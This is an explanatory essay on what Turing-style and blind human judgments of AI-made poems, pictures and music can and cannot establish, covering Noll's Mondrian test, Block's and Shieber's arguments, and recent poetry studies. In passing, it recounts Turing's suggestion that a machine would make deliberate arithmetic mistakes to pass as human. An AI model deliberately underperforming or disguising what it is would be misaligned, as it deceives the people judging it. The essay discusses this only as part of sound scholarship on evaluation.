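# What human indistinguishability judgments can and cannot certify about AI capability and quality

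## The kinds of test and what each one asks

A human indistinguishability judgment is a person's decision about whether a human or a machine produced a text, picture, piece of music or conversation. Researchers, companies and journalists collect these decisions, often along with opinions on which of two unlabelled works is better, and cite them as evidence of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The idea dates from 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines through conversation. Researchers have since applied it to poems, paintings and music. The person who decides is the judge, though some studies use "rater" or "voter" instead.

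In the four main kinds of test, judges hold a conversation, identify whether a person or an AI made a finished work, rate a work on a scale, or choose the better of two works. Judges answer a different question in each, so a good result in one does not guarantee a good result in another.

### Four procedures

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with what he called the imitation game. In its first version, an interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In the version that became famous, the interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and must say which is the computer.

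*Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions*, a 2022 survey of ways to judge machine-made music, notes that Turing left much of his test's design open, including the number of interrogators, their qualifications and the length of the test. Organisers have made these choices differently. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, distinguishes a paired form, in which the judge questions a human and a machine, from a "viva voce" form, in which the judge questions one respondent and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In both forms the judge chooses the questions and can follow up on suspicious answers.

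In an identification test, judges say which works a person made and which a machine made. When the works are already finished, judges cannot question the maker as they could in the original Turing test. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, call this version the modified Turing test and warn against treating it as the original. A pass shows that the system's products were indistinguishable from human ones, but Lamb and colleagues see no ground for concluding that the system is intelligent. They also report the objections of Alison Pease and Simon Colton, who hold that the test encourages pastiche and keeps from judges how and why someone made the work. Lamb and colleagues would reserve the test for systems whose designers want human-like work. *Towards Evaluation of Autonomously Generated Musical Compositions* (2022) takes a similar view of music. A program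 that composed well in an unfamiliar style could fail the test.

Many identification tests use a forced choice, a question that makes the judge pick one of two options, so that guessing gives 50% correct.

In the third procedure, judges score each work on a scale, and nobody needs to mention machines. Lamb and colleagues consider one such method, the psychologist Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, much better established than the modified Turing test. A team of experts in the relevant field rates the creativity of each work, with each expert working alone. They are given no criteria and are told only to use the full scale. The assessment succeeds if most of the experts agree, and in practice they do if they are expert enough.

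Rating tests and identification tests can give different results. *Studies*, a news item from ArtsJournal, describes an experiment in which people both rated images and guessed their origin. The guesses were right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet people gave lower ratings to the images they thought were computer-generated, whether they rated before or after guessing. It is less clear whether this belief lowered the ratings, since people may also decide that an unattractive picture must be computer-generated.

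The fourth procedure is blind preference, in which the judge picks the better of two works without knowing who or what made them. Crowd-rated leaderboards, which rank AI models by the votes of many people, work this way. The vote only ranks the two works against each other, so a bad poem can win if the other is worse. Unless the organiser states a standard, judges decide for themselves what "better" means.

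### Noll's experiment of 1966

A. Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, combined identification with blind preference in an early experiment on computer art. He had been programming a computer to draw abstract pictures since 1962. He told Dodds (2023), in *The Interview*, that somebody then suggested taking a painting and seeing whether a computer could make a similar one.

Noll picked "Composition With Lines" (1917) by the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian, a black-and-white picture of short vertical and horizontal bars in a roughly circular field. He chose it largely because it suited his plotter, which traced lines on a cathode ray tube for a camera to photograph and could draw solid black bars very easily (Noll, 1966, *Computers and the Visual Arts*). He noticed that the bars near the top of the painting were shorter and that lengths and widths otherwise looked random, but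 Mondrian seemed to have placed the bars by some scheme that covered the space almost evenly. Noll's program imitated the outline and the bars but did not attempt the scheme.

Noll (1966) explains in *Human or Machine* that the program placed each bar at random inside a circle with a radius of 450 units and gave it an equal chance of being vertical or horizontal. Lengths varied at random between 10 and 60 units and widths between 7 and 10. If a bar fell inside a parabola at the top of the picture, the program shortened it by a factor that depended on its distance from the parabola's edge. Noll worked by trial and error until the result looked reasonably like the Mondrian. The main remaining difference was that Mondrian's picture was more orderly.

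Subjects could have used the difference in quality between a photograph of a painting and a print from microfilm as a clue. Noll photocopied both pictures so that only the patterns differed. He labelled the copies A and B and alternated which picture carried which letter.

A hundred people took part, 98 of them Bell Labs employees. Noll classed 69 as technical (engineers, physicists and chemists, with some technicians and programmers) and 31 as non-technical (clerks, typists, stenographers and secretaries). Each filled in a background sheet, which described the study as an exploratory experiment on aesthetic factors in abstract art, and then two questionnaires. The identification questionnaire said that one picture was a photograph of a painting by Mondrian and the other a photograph of a drawing by an IBM 7094 computer, and asked which the computer had done. The preference questionnaire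 asked which picture the subject "most strongly liked or preferred". Both asked for reasons. Half the subjects answered the preference questionnaire first.

Only 28% correctly identified the computer's picture, and the rest thought the computer had made the Mondrian. Fifty-nine percent preferred the computer's picture.

| Group | Subjects | Preferred the computer picture | Identified it correctly |
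|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 59% | 28% |
| Technical staff | 69 | 59% | 35% |
| Non-technical staff | 31 | 58% | 13% |
| Staff aged under 30 | 61 | 69% | 18% |
| Staff aged from 30 to 45 | 31 | 48% | 42% |
| Staff aged over 45 | 8 | 25% | 50% |
| Like abstract art | 34 | 76% | 26% |
| Indifferent to it | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Dislike it | 20 | 45% | 35% |

The subjects' written reasons help explain the figures. Subjects described the computer picture as neater, more varied, more imaginative and more soothing than the Mondrian, and one found golden rectangles among its random bars. Non-technical staff tended to associate randomness with human creativity. They apparently expected a computer's work to be mechanical and orderly, so they attributed the orderly picture, Mondrian's, to the computer. Noll thought that the technical staff paid less attention to the difference in randomness and so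 came closer to guessing. If so, their higher score owes little to skill at recognising a computer's work.

Noll found that subjects who mistook the origin of the pictures preferred the computer's version about as often as those who got it right. Preferences were also the same whether or not subjects had already learned from the identification questionnaire that one picture came from a computer.

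### Three claims that a result might support

A resemblance claim is the claim that certain judges could not tell certain machine works from certain human works. Noll's identification figure supports such a claim about these hundred people and this pair of photocopies. He noted that photocopying had removed any effect of the painting's size or of Mondrian's technique, and that he had used only one painting and one random output of the program. Even a perfect score for resemblance would have shown mainly that he had imitated the painting well. Noll added that more elaborate programming would undoubtedly produce a pair that nobody could tell apart, and that experiments like his would then reveal little.

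A quality claim is the claim that the machine's works are as good as the human works by a stated standard. The 59% preference is the closest thing to one here, and its standard is what Bell Labs staff liked. Noll cautioned that people do not generally accept that a jury can determine artistic merit. In *Computers and the Visual Arts* he wrote that the result neither discredited Mondrian nor made the computer the greater artist. The dispute continued in 2023, when Noll cited the preference result in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*. The critic Jed Perl replied that offering such a vote as evidence was philistine and downgraded Mondrian. Perl rejected the standard itself, so a larger majority would not have answered his objection.

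The strongest claim is that the system has a capability, meaning that it can reliably do what the human maker can do, on new tasks as well as those shown. Noll's experiment provides almost no evidence for such a claim. His program could only draw bars in a circle, imitating a composition that Mondrian had devised. Noll himself wrote that humans had conceived both patterns and that the computer was only a medium under the programmer's control. In *AI and Art*, Schubbach lists the human work behind the comparison. Noll chose a painting the machine could imitate, wrote a program solely to imitate it, ran the program several times, selected the closest match, cropped it and photocopied it. Noll later described the experiment a little more boldly, as a "crude approximation to Turing's experiment" in 1967 and, with some hedging, as "a crude Turing test of machine intelligence" in the 2023 letter.

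Readers of more recent tests draw the same inference with less hedging. The blogger Scott Alexander ran an online test in which people guessed whether pictures were AI-generated and named their favourite. The most common favourite was an AI-generated café scene. The podcaster Liron Shapira announced that the test "proves AI is creative". The newsletter writer Max Read objected that the data could not support that conclusion. Image generators may well have been creative, but a score on a fixed set of pictures is evidence about those pictures, and a claim about capability needs evidence from new tasks.

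### What else can produce a pass

When judges mistake a machine's work for a human's, or prefer it, the machine's competence is one possible explanation. The result may also come from the works, the judges, the framing (what judges are told about the works and what they are asked) or how their answers are counted.

Noll's choice of painting favoured the machine because it consisted of short black bars, as few famous paintings do. A different comparison image can reverse the result, even with the same painter. The psychologist Chris McManus showed people a computer image of a real Mondrian and a similar image with the pattern digitally distorted. The Independent reported that most could tell which was genuine.

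Noll's judges had little or no artistic training and worked among computers and engineers. He thought that artists, or people from a less technological setting, might have answered differently. He later tested part of this idea with other computer-generated patterns and found no special preferences among people with artistic training, though that experiment measured what people liked, not what they could identify. Frank (2021), in *The Work of Art in an Age of Mechanical Generation*, raises the same worry about a 2017 study that its promoters called a "visual Turing test". AI-generated pictures fooled its subjects at least 75% of the time, but the subjects were not experts in art or AI, and they answered by gut feeling, without stated criteria.

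Noll told his subjects that a computer had drawn one of the pictures but not that it had placed the bars at random. If they had known that, many of the typists and secretaries might have reversed their answers. Noll guessed in a 2011 interview with Pellegrini, in *On computer art*, that repeating the experiment would give the same results. That is doubtful for the identification half, because the 1966 errors depended heavily on what people then expected of a computer.

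Whether something passes a test depends on which score counts as a pass. In Noll's test, 72% of subjects gave the same wrong answer. His picture passed easily if a pass means that most judges were wrong, but not if it means that judges could see no difference, which would put the score near 50%.

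## Decide what the result is meant to show

Organisers need to decide what they want to claim before they choose works or judges, because resemblance, quality and capability require different tests. Capability is the hardest to establish. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about a closely related question, whether a machine that passed Turing's conversation test would have to be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates whether a machine will pass from what a pass would show. Language models have since passed some conversation tests, but what a pass shows is still an open question.

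Intelligence is a broader notion than capability, but both debates depend on whether a limited sample of good answers can reveal a general ability.

### The case for conversation as strong evidence

Turing's judge can ask about anything and would soon identify a machine that knew only one subject. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour, and his sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move.

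The judge can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well in a sonnet that opens "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the poet answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

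Turing doubted that anyone would dismiss a machine that kept giving such answers as "an easy contrivance". He took that phrase to cover tricks such as playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A recording could hardly give sensible answers to whatever the examiner asked about the sonnet.

In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) argued that people underestimate how much the test demands. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a post to an AI mailing list, relayed Dennett's comparison with a quick test of whether a city is great. A visitor might check only for a few things, such as a symphony orchestra and a Rembrandt, because a city that has them almost certainly has much else that makes a city great. Likewise, a machine that could survive unrestricted questioning would almost certainly have many abilities that the judge never tested. The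 quick test fails if a small town learns what is on the list, hires an orchestra and borrows a Rembrandt.

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the appeal of this position with another comparison. People who doubt the test think of intelligence as something like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child can fake the symptoms to stay home from school. Supporters think of it as something like fluency in Italian. If a man called Pietro spoke perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he was only faking fluency to win a scholarship. Capability claims fit the second comparison better because they concern what a system can do, not what goes on inside it. But an hour of good Italian is strong evidence only if Pietro could not have known in advance what his listener would say.

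### Block's machine of stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up stored replies. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers picks out the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team writes them as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have answered. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence,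 it finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue like this for an hour, whatever the judge types. Yet Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since any clever pun it makes was thought of by one of the programmers.

Block himself raised the objection that such a machine would have to be vast. He started from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute one. He added that the machine might be physically possible if matter in some part of the universe can be divided without limit.

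He also suggested a more practical version. People in a long test ramble, misread questions and complain of boredom, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a smaller store with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program. That program imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and returning stock replies. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

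Someone claiming only capability could accept Block's full machine, because if it can answer anything sensibly for an hour, it has that capability, however it works. Incomplete versions do threaten the claim, because a machine might hold good replies to the questions that judges happen to ask and fail on most others.

### Shieber's answer, step by step

Shieber agrees with Block that passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. He proposes a slightly weaker standard, under which a test can prove something with a small, calculable chance of error. He takes the idea from interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In these proofs, a verifier sends random challenges to a prover, who can keep meeting them only by having the knowledge or ability being tested.

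His example uses two large networks of points and lines. The prover says that they differ in structure, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier cannot check this directly, so she secretly picks one network at random, scrambles its labels and sends it to the prover, who must say which one she picked. He can always work out the answer if the networks differ in structure, but if they don't, the scrambled copy matches both and he can only guess. His chance of guessing correctly in all *k* rounds is then 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

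To get from a sample to a general capacity, Shieber imagines a black dartboard with one red region. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the region very probably covers more than half the board. Now let the board stand for all possible conversations and the red region for those in which the machine would reply sensibly. Shieber counts a machine as having a general capacity if the red region covers at least half the board, including conversations that nobody will ever hold. The judge samples *k* conversations at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly in more than 75% of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity will pass is then below

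e<sup>−*k*/16</sup>.

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A machine that replies sensibly in 90% of all conversations could also fail through bad luck, but the probability of that also shrinks exponentially as the number of conversations grows.

The 50% and 75% thresholds are only examples. If *l* is the share of conversations that counts as a capacity and *s* is the pass mark, the limit becomes e<sup>−*ck*</sup>, where *c* = (*s* − *l*)<sup>2</sup> / 2(1 − *l*). A judge needs more conversations for the same assurance when the two thresholds are closer together. A required capacity of 80% and a pass mark of 82.5% would take 40 times as many.

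The remaining step is to exclude stored replies. Storing replies to the conversations that a judge actually holds takes little space. Storing replies to half of all possible conversations takes an amount of space that grows exponentially with their length. Beyond some length, nothing in the universe could hold them. Shieber calculates that length as follows:

1. He assumes that one bit of information could fit into each cube with sides of 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, about the smallest length that has meaning in physics. That gives 10<sup>105</sup> bits per cubic metre.
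2. The part of the universe that could affect a given place has a volume below 10<sup>79</sup> cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10<sup>184</sup> bits. He rounds this up to 10<sup>200</sup>.
3. A full store must double in size with each extra bit of conversation. The longest conversation it could cover therefore has log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>200</sup> bits, or roughly 670.
4. English carries about one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 670 characters or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak.

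Shieber argues that Block's suggestion about endlessly divisible matter does not escape the limit, because current physics restricts how much information a space can hold however finely matter divides. Even large errors in the physics would make little difference. If the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, still less than five minutes of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, later refined the estimate to 36.6 seconds, or about 27 seconds if signals from distant parts of the store must arrive in time for the reply. A store with a one-mile radius and a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre would run out after 5.6 seconds.

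Shieber says that he has not shown the Turing test to be sufficient for intelligence. He has shown only that Block's argument against it fails, and another argument might succeed. He offers interactive proof as an analogy, not a formal proof about conversations. His storage calculation does not rule out Weizenbaum's kind of trickery, because a program that makes up shallow replies as it goes along needs very little storage. Only a judge who asks awkward questions and notices bad answers can catch such a program.

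### The conditions for a capability claim

Shieber's argument works only if judges can question freely. If they keep to subjects that the machine handles well, they sample only a narrow range of the possible questions. Shieber calls the result a "cooked demo", which can look very convincing to anyone who did not arrange it. He therefore holds that a transcript proves nothing to a third party, who cannot know whether the judge chose the questions freely and kept them secret. Readers of a published test are in this position. Shieber accepts that readers of any scientific paper are too, and that they rely on trust in the publishing system and on replication.

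Organisers also need to make sure that the answers come from the machine. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other, so each judge is talking to a human.

The test must be long enough for a judge to find the gaps in an incomplete store of replies. Shieber's one-minute test rules out only a complete store.

The judge must be competent, since the calculation assumes that someone can recognise a sensible reply. Block thought that clever but mindless programs might fool almost any judge, and that success would depend on how suspicious the judge was and how much they knew about machines. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher William Rapaport takes up Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person does not notice or does not care that the other party is a machine, and "aggressive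 probing", in which an AI expert looks for differences from a human. Only aggressive probing comes close to what Shieber's argument requires.

Finally, judges must repeat the test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Shieber quotes, Turing said that each jury should judge quite a number of times and sometimes face a real man. Otherwise its members could answer "machine" every time without thinking. Rapaport would ask whether a system has consistently passed many tests with many judges. The number need not be enormous, because Shieber's formula gives only an upper limit. By exact calculation, a system that can do half of all tasks has about a 2% chance of succeeding at 15 or more of 20 randomly chosen tasks.

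Finished poems and pictures meet few of these conditions. The judge asks no questions, so the machine needs only one good work, which it might have copied or somebody might have picked from hundreds of attempts. A longer poem does not help, because the judge's own contributions to a conversation create more possibilities than any machine could store, and a finished poem includes no such contributions. A machine could pass by replaying Turing's recorded sonnet. Organisers can still recruit competent judges and show them many works, but the works are a fair sample of the machine's ability only if nobody has selected the best.

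Organisers can restore some of the questioning by letting judges set the tasks. Loughran and O'Neill's *Generative Music Evaluation* (2016) describes a test in which the judge gives the same instruction to a human composer and a machine, perhaps naming a style or an abstract idea, and then decides which piece is the human's. In *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* (2011), Alison Pease and Simon Colton suggest asking an artist or art program to draw "something warm", to change the rules of Impressionism and draw in the new style, or to show its best painting and explain why it is good. They thought no system then came close to passing such a test. AI models now draw pictures on request and answer questions about them, so organisers can run such a test.

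### The dispute over creative work

Some researchers defend tests that use finished works. Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins, who study music with computers, proposed an identification test for music called the discrimination test. The passages in the test might, for example, all be in the style of Bach. According to Pease and Colton, Pearce and Wiggins wanted an objective measure that could disprove a claim about a program.

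Pearce and Wiggins defend their test mainly by arguing that most creative work takes place within an existing style. They cite the psychologist Alan Garnham, who pointed out that the composers of the greatest symphonies did not invent the symphony. They also argue that the test rewards the right amount of novelty, because listeners in their experiments could pick out machine pieces that were either too strange or too predictable. Responding to the objection that creativity depends on how a maker works, they cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's point that deep enough interaction with a system reveals its processes. But listeners in their test hear recordings and cannot interact with the composer, so this reply does not support the test. Pearce and Wiggins regarded the evaluation of creativity as an extension of their framework that they had not fully developed.

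The case for relying on indistinguishability judgments is strongest when the claim is narrow. If listeners who know Bach well cannot tell a program's new chorales from his, and the test uses many chorales that nobody has hand-picked, that is good evidence that the program can write chorales in Bach's style.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted by Pease and Colton, offered a more generous standard. An art program passes her version of the Turing test if its work is "indistinguishable from one produced by a human being", "and/or" if people see it as having as much aesthetic value as a human's work. A program can therefore pass without its work being mistaken for a human's. Boden thought that several programs had already passed, including AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, whose pictures hung in galleries around the world, and Emmy, David Cope's program for composing in the style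 of Mozart and others. She considered it a clear pass when a computer work of changing coloured stripes was exhibited alongside Rothko.

Pease and Colton reply that the "or" between Boden's two criteria lets a program pass even if nobody has tried to tell its work from a human's. They accept the criteria as a measure of cultural impact but not of creativity in the software. Boden's list included Richard Brown's *Starfish*, a computer-generated starfish that seemed trapped in a glass table and reacted to visitors' movements and sounds. Pease and Colton admire it, but point out that people conceived, designed, programmed and evaluated it, while the software made no aesthetic judgements. Boden's criteria correspond to a resemblance claim and a quality claim. *Starfish* illustrates how a work can satisfy the quality claim without the program having an artist's capability.

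Pease and Colton also object to identification tests in general, partly because the tests involve no interaction. They add that such tests treat human creativity as a single style, even though readers can often tell a child's writing from an adult's without considering the child less creative for it.

The tests also remove context. Pease and Colton cite a poetry reviewer named Askew, who would consider a poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it, but insightful if a man had. An identification test must hide who wrote the work. Organisers therefore have to choose between judges who lack context and judges who may be prejudiced against computers.

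Their last main objection is that the tests reward imitation and surface effects. Photoshop filters can make a photograph look remarkably Impressionist without any innovation. AARON used random irregularities to make its lines look hand-drawn, and Hofstadter suspected that this simple technique was a major reason viewers credited the program with artistic insight. The objection is strong against the claim that a program is original, because successful imitation is poor evidence of originality, but much weaker against the narrow claim that a program can write Bach-style chorales, where imitation is the task.

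### Why failing is weak evidence

If judges reliably recognise a machine's work, the resemblance claim is false for those judges and works, but the machine may still be as good as a human or better. Turing himself noted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might likewise think very differently from a man. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it would not matter if some machine did pass. His argument therefore depends on a machine passing, and he drew no conclusion from failures.

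A machine can also fail an indistinguishability test by being too good. Turing expected critics to say that its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would expose it, and he replied that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In his sample dialogue, the answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the slip, a system that gave the right answer at once would be more capable and easier to recognise as a machine. Similarly, Loughran and O'Neill see no reason to treat human ability as the upper limit in music, and think that judging programs by whether they fool people may underrate them.

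Other machines may fail only because they differ from humans. Block suggested that a good judge might recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish style". Asking judges to rate its intelligence instead might not help, since they could rate it lower for the same style. He also distinguished a capacity from a disposition to use it. A chatbot trained to say truthfully that it is an AI will fail as soon as a judge asks whether it is one, however well it can converse.

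Humans fail identification tests too. Mondrian failed Noll's, and nobody would conclude that he could not paint like a human.

When judges identify the machine, organisers can learn more from the result by asking how they recognised it. A sonnet with 13 lines or an illegal chess move is a fault that bears on the capability being tested, while an unusual number of semicolons is only a difference in style. For some tasks, organisers can avoid this ambiguity by checking the work directly, as mathematicians do with machine-checked proofs.

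| Claim | Evidence it requires | What follows if judges recognise the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Judges who try to tell the works apart do no better than chance | The claim is false for those judges and works |
| Quality | Competent judges, who do not know the makers, find the machine's works at least as good by a standard stated beforehand | Nothing, unless the clue was a fault by that standard |
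| Capability | The machine succeeds at many new tasks from the whole range that the claim covers, with no human selection of results, under expert questioning or direct checks | Nothing, unless the clue was an error in the task |

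## Choose the works to be compared

Judges in an identification test see only a few works. The organiser can make the test easy or hard by choosing which human works and machine outputs to include, and their length and style. A widely reported poetry experiment from 2024 shows how much can depend on these choices.

### Porter and Machery's hundred poems

For their paper "AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably", Brian Porter and Edouard Machery chose ten English-language poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They took five poems by each poet from an online database, choosing only poems that were under 30 lines and not among the poet's ten most popular. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write a short poem "in the style of" each poet and kept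 the first five results, regardless of quality.

Each of 1,634 people recruited online read ten poems in random order, five by one poet and five ChatGPT imitations of that poet, and said whether a human or an AI had written each one. Of the 16,340 judgments, 46.6% were correct, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Human poets wrote all five of the poems least often judged to be human work, and ChatGPT wrote four of the five most often judged to be human work.

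Porter and Machery think that readers took difficulty for machine incoherence. When readers explained their answers, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about ChatGPT's. One of the human poems, Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", is a satire from 1915 on a newspaper that no longer exists. It compares the paper's readers to a field of corn and mentions La Rochefoucauld, a French moralist of the 17th century. ChatGPT's poems had obvious subjects, such as sadness in an imitation of Plath, and rarely used complex metaphors. Readers expected nonsense from a machine, so they blamed the machine for poems they could not follow. (In a second experiment, readers also rated ChatGPT's poems more highly.)

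ChatGPT's poems rhymed throughout more often than the human ones (89% compared with 40%), but readers may also have expected AI to be bad at rhyme. The evidence that they expected this is weaker.

If this explanation is right, the score depended on how difficult the human poems were as well as on how well ChatGPT wrote. In 1990, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 16 judges 28 questions about poems, some of them written by his program, the Cybernetic Poet. The judges got 48% right, according to *Meeting 24, Discussion*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. Few people would conclude from the similar scores that Kurzweil's program wrote about as well as ChatGPT.

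### Davis's rule

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, called Porter and Machery's title misleading. He read the whole collection and found that a simple rule separates most of the poems. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if the poem

- is a Shakespearean sonnet,
- is a single couplet, or
- consists of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB (in neighbouring pairs) or ABAB (in alternate lines).

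It attributes every other poem to a human.

The rule correctly classifies 87.8% of ChatGPT's poems and 88% of the human ones. Davis left out one of ChatGPT's imitations of Chaucer because ChatGPT had copied lines from the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. The six human poems that the rule misclassifies are one by Ginsberg and all five by Shakespeare, which are sonnets.

Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, so it might score lower on new ones. He tested it on the 702 poems in a 1987 anthology, and it classified 85% of them correctly. The anthology contained nothing by ChatGPT, so this result supports only the rule's ability to recognize human poems. The rule can't distinguish Shakespeare's sonnets from ChatGPT's imitations, since those are sonnets too. It also describes one model's habits under one prompt, so we shouldn't expect it to work on a newer model's poems.

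A reader could have used other clues. Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems alternate stressed and unstressed syllables, they use easier vocabulary, and Davis found no literary or historical allusions in them. All five imitations of Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". Four of the five real Chaucer poems are in Middle English, while the only medieval feature of most of the imitations is the word "doth". Davis thinks readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind, though he did not test this.

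He also questions the choice of poets. The real poems were "rather difficult and spiky", and he suggests that readers might have preferred Longfellow, Tennyson, Housman, Kipling, Frost, Millay, Dorothy Parker or Brian Bilston. Readers disliked difficult poems well before computers could write poetry. In 1929 the critic I. A. Richards reported what his students wrote about thirteen poems whose authors he had concealed. Some praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later called "spurious bombast", while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received.

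Davis was discussing which poems people like, but Porter and Machery's explanation implies that easier human poems would also have seemed more human. If the test had used such poems, readers might have scored above 50% without any change in ChatGPT's poems. Davis's rule would probably have done worse, because Housman and several of the others often wrote in rhymed four-line stanzas.

These readers, most of whom seldom read poetry, could not tell the poems apart, but the poems differed in ways that anyone could see once told where to look.

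### The machine's first, random or best work

Porter and Machery took ChatGPT's first five poems for each poet, so nobody could accuse them of hiding its failures. Many demonstrations use the best outputs instead. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) measured how much difference this makes, using GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that was far weaker than ChatGPT.

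The two researchers gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it produced several continuations of each. They agreed on the best continuation to show one group of judges, and picked one at random from the same outputs for the other group. Judges saw ten pairs, each made up of a human poem and a GPT-2 poem with the same first two lines, and could earn €0.50 for identifying the origin correctly.

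Judges identified an average of 6.55 pairs out of ten when the poems were random and 5.37 when they were hand-picked, a score not significantly better than guessing. This difference is solid evidence that selection matters. The evidence that the hand-picked poems were indistinguishable is much weaker, because only 96 judges saw them, their average score was slightly above five, and a further analysis favoured pure guessing by odds of less than two to one.

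Selection does not always have such an effect. *Between the AI and Me* (2024) tested it on music with 32 fans of progressive metal, a complex, guitar-heavy style of rock. The researchers generated 200 pieces in each of two genres, then took ten at random and ten they considered best. In progressive metal, the hand-picked and random clips got significantly different ratings for creativity and for whether AI had generated them, but in rock they did not. Selection can help only if some outputs are better than others and the person choosing can tell which.

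#### A worked example: the best of ten

Suppose a program writes a convincing poem 30% of the time. Judges see one of its poems beside a human poem and must say which is the program's. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they always recognise an unconvincing poem and guess when the poem is convincing.

If the organiser picks the program's poems at random, judges recognise 70% of them and guess correctly on half of the other 30%. They score 85%, so the program clearly fails.

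Now suppose the organiser generates ten poems for each pair and keeps the best. Judges will recognise the program's poem only if all ten are unconvincing, which has a probability of 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.8%. In the other 97.2% of pairs they guess, so their score is 2.8% plus half of 97.2%, or about 51%, and the same program now passes.

In general, if a share *p* of the program's poems is convincing and the organiser keeps the best of *n*, the judges' expected score is

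50% + 50% × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of poems that are convincing | Judges' score, random poems | Judges' score, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 10% | 95% | 67% |
| 20% | 90% | 55% |
| 30% | 85% | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |

When the poems are chosen at random, a score near 50% means that nearly all of the program's poems are convincing, but when each poem is the best of ten, it means only that nearly every batch of ten contains a convincing one. The last two rows are almost the same in the right-hand column, so the test no longer distinguishes a program that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time.

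Real selection helps less than this, because people miss good poems and because the ten outputs may share the same faults. Selection can still be the right procedure, since someone who uses AI to write a poem can generate ten and keep one, and human poets throw away drafts too. The best of ten is a fair test of what a person can produce with the program, but not of what the program will produce when nobody is choosing.

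#### Help from the prompt

People can also help a machine before it writes anything. In *The Pen and the Processor*, Deni Béchard (2025) tested three levels of help with GPT-4, using 20 poems by respected poets of the late 18th to early 20th centuries. At the highest level, GPT-4 was given the human poem to imitate. At the middle level it worked from a detailed description of the poem, and at the lowest it got only the subject, in six words or fewer, and the approximate length. The 236 participants identified the AI poems more accurately as the help decreased. A close imitation keeps many of the human poet's decisions, so a pass at the highest level is weaker evidence that GPT-4 can write a convincing poem from scratch.

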